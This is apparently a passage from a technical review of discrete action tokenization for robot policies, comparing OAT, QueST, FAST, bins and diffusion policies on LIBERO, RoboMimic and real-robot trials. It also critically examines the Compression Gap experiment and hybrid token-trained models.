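Learned codes avoid this problem. An encoder network summarises the chunk in a few short lists of numbers, a quantiser rounds each list to one of a fixed number of codes, and a decoder network turns any sequence of codes back into a movement. QueST, one such design, encodes the whole chunk in 8 tokens. *FASTer* (2025) uses residual codes, where each code after the first encodes the error left by the previous ones, and generates the tokens in blocks.

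Ordered action tokenization (OAT) also uses 8 tokens, but it trains the decoder to reconstruct the movement when the later tokens are missing. The encoder therefore learns to put the general shape of the movement into the first token and the details into the later ones. A robot that is short of time can stop generating tokens at any point after the first and still execute a valid movement.

*OAT* compares these codes with a diffusion policy under the same conditions. The table gives the time for one prediction and the success rates on two simulated benchmarks and in 40 trials with a real robot arm.

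| Method | Tokens per chunk (LIBERO) | Does every sequence decode? | Time on LIBERO | LIBERO | RoboMimic | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 224 | yes | 517 ms | 14.4% | 39.5% | 12 of 40 |
| FAST | 44 on average | no | 114 ms | 23.0% | 24.0% | 14 of 40 |
| QueST | 8 | yes | 27 ms | 48.2% | 66.9% | 19 of 40 |
| OAT | 8 | yes | 27 ms | 56.3% | 73.1% | 32 of 40 |
| Diffusion policy | – | – | 42 ms | 36.6% | 67.1% | 25 of 40 |

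The order of the tokens accounts for much of OAT's success. Training the same network without hiding the later tokens lowered the success rate to 35.2% on LIBERO and 61.1% on RoboMimic. Executing only the first of the eight ordered tokens gave success rates of 11.7% and 50.8%. The real arm often came close to the goal but failed at the final insertion when it used fewer than four tokens.

These results don't support a general preference for bins. Bins lost the least information but were among the least successful, while the two learned codes did much better despite the theoretical risk. The ranking also depends on chunk length. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, bins did about as well as learned codes with chunks of eight steps, although the paper's set-up also differed in other ways.

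FAST has performed very differently in different studies. Pertsch and colleagues trained a large model, π0, with FAST on 10,000 hours of robot data. It matched the diffusion version of π0 with up to five times less training, and FAST worked on fast, dexterous tasks where bins failed completely. In the comparison above, FAST did worse than bins on three of four simulated benchmarks. That comparison used small networks of about 5 million parameters and rejected every invalid sequence, as *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* explains. Each team also found that its own code performed best, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence than either result.

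The number of tokens matters less in larger models if the network can predict several at once. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* extends OAT to vision-language models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, using 16 tokens per chunk. Generating the tokens in blocks of growing size takes 5 network calls instead of 16. This left the average success rate of the 3-billion-parameter model unchanged at about 64%, but reduced that of the smaller model from 56.8% to 50.6%. The encoding must be trained for block prediction. Using blocks with tokens trained for one-by-one prediction reduced success on LIBERO from 79.7% to 66.3%.

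### Some wrong tokens are worse than others

Log-loss depends only on the probability given to the correct token, so it is the same whether the rest goes to a token that would move the hand a millimetre too far or to one that would move it in the opposite direction. A network can learn from the data which tokens represent similar actions, but the encoding already contains this information.

In *CAP* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the decoder reads a vector for each token, and a token gets a higher probability the closer its vector is to the network's output. With the codes unchanged, a version with fixed vectors raised the average success rate across eight codes by 8.2 percentage points on RoboMimic, 19.0 on LIBERO and 5.8 on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots.

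The network barely improved at predicting the right token, but for most of the codes its wrong tokens decoded to movements closer to the right one. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the success rate fell sharply, to 1.6% for one code. Accuracy in reconstructing movements again predicted success poorly. On a real robot, the code with the lowest reconstruction error succeeded in 6.7% of trials with an ordinary prediction layer and 45.0% with the new one.

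*ActionPiece* (2026) builds a similar idea into the discrete code itself. It trains the encoder and quantiser to preserve the physical order of movements, so that neighbouring codes decode to similar actions.

### The Compression Gap experiment

Shiba (2026) argues in *The Compression Gap* that encoding actions as discrete tokens limits how much a robot can gain from better vision. Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 can distinguish $1000^8 = 10^{24}$ movements, which is about 80 bits. By the data-processing inequality, the executed movement can't carry more information than that about the camera image. If the tokens already use all of this capacity, a better vision network cannot improve the movement. A diffusion policy outputs continuous actions, so it has no such fixed limit.

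To test this, Shiba replaced ResNet-18, a small vision network, with SigLIP, a stronger one trained on images and text from the web. The table gives success rates on the ten LIBERO tasks for two sizes of policy network.

| Policy | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, medium | 36.4% | 57.6% | 21.2 |
| Diffusion, large | 44.0% | 70.0% | 26.0 |
| OAT, medium | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 |
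| OAT, large | 48.0% | 58.4% | 10.4 |

The diffusion policy gained far more at both sizes, as the argument predicts. But each figure is the best of several evaluations during a single training run, and Shiba left repeated runs to future work. With 500 trials per evaluation, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 3 points from chance in the trials alone, and variation between training runs adds to that. The gain of 3.6 points could easily be noise, but gains above 20 points almost certainly aren't.

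OAT also had less to gain, because the medium version was already 17 points ahead of the medium diffusion policy with the weak vision network. With SigLIP, the two medium policies were practically equal, and only the large diffusion policy clearly overtook OAT.

The experiment doesn't show that the tokens reached their limit of 80 bits. LIBERO provides 50 recordings for each of the ten tasks, and a typical recording has about 260 steps, so a chunk has roughly 130,000 recorded starting points, which 17 bits are enough to number. A robot also needs movements that aren't in the recordings, and a learned code wastes some bits, but 80 bits is not obviously too few. The gain of 10.4 points in the large size also suggests that better vision can still improve results with these tokens.

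With two stronger vision networks, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, medium-sized diffusion policies reached 62.8% and 63.8%, but OAT fell to 44.2% and 51.0%. Variation between runs, or difficulty learning from the new image features, seems a more likely cause of the 13-point loss than a limit on capacity, which would only explain why OAT stopped improving.

Shiba treats varying the vocabulary size as the causal test. If capacity is the limit, a larger vocabulary should let OAT benefit more from SigLIP. *OAT* had already varied the vocabulary in the same way, with five random seeds per size. The last column shows its averages for comparison with the ResNet-18 runs.

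| Vocabulary | Bits per chunk | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain in points | Average in *OAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 | 56.3% |
| 1,920 | 87 | 42.6% | 57.8% | 15.2 | 54.6% |
| 4,375 | 97 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 4.0 | 46.9% |

The gain from using SigLIP instead of ResNet-18 rises to 15.2 points with the middle vocabulary, then falls back almost to where it started. The rise comes from an 11-point drop in the ResNet-18 result, while the SigLIP result changed by only 0.4 points. Shiba reads the drop as a sign that the larger vocabulary exposed the weakness of the vision network. But the five-seed average for the middle vocabulary was 54.6%, with a standard error of about 1 point. Using that average instead of 42.6% would reduce the gain to 3.2 points and remove the evidence for a causal effect.

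The results of *CAP* are also evidence against capacity being the main limit in policies of this kind. Its codes had 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 128, or 56 bits per chunk of eight steps, and success on LIBERO rose by 19 points on average with the same codes. The way those policies predicted the tokens had held them back. The Compression Gap may still exist for smaller vocabularies or more precise tasks. An experiment to establish it would have to repeat the training runs and measure how much of the capacity the tokens use.

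### Continuous outputs and tokens used only in training

A sequence model doesn't need a finite alphabet for its actions, because the chain rule also works for probability densities and a network can generate continuous actions one after another. In *Physical Autoregressive Model for Robotic Manipulation without Action Pretraining*, Song, Qin and colleagues (2025) built PAR, a model of this kind, from a network trained to predict video. PAR predicts camera images and actions in turn. For each action, the main network outputs a vector, which a small diffusion network uses to turn random noise into an action. Training minimises the squared error in predicting the noise, rather than log-loss over tokens.

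On three simulated tasks, PAR succeeded in 100% of attempts at pushing a cube, 73% at picking one up and 48% at stacking two. It averaged 74%, compared with 69% for an ordinary diffusion policy, which did much better at stacking (80%) but worse at picking up (40%). RDT, a policy pretrained on many other robot actions, averaged 84%. Song and colleagues argue that continuous actions avoid the drift that rounding causes over long tasks. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the policies differ in much more than rounding.

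Hybrid systems use action tokens only for training. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* tests a version in which a vision-language model learns to predict action tokens by minimizing log-loss. A separate action network takes as input the model's internal representation of the images and instructions, and learns to produce continuous movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The action network's errors are blocked from changing the vision-language model during training. When the system runs, the robot executes only the continuous output.

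The rounding error therefore never reaches the motors, and an invalid token sequence can do no damage. The choice of code still affects the robot's performance, because it determines what the vision-language model learns to represent. The first OAT token outlines the whole movement, whereas the first token with bins covers only one coordinate, so OAT requires the model to form a rough plan from the image and the instruction alone.

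With one vision-language model, hybrids trained on OAT averaged 59.0% over four simulated benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for QueST and 58.3% for ACodec, another learned code. All three averages were higher than those with bins or FAST. With the other model, OAT had the highest average (62.5%), although QueST did better on one benchmark (33.0% against 27.5%). OAT's ordered tokens therefore had no consistent advantage over the other learned codes, unlike in the small policies that execute their tokens. The comparison did not include an action network trained without tokens, so it does not measure how much token prediction contributes.
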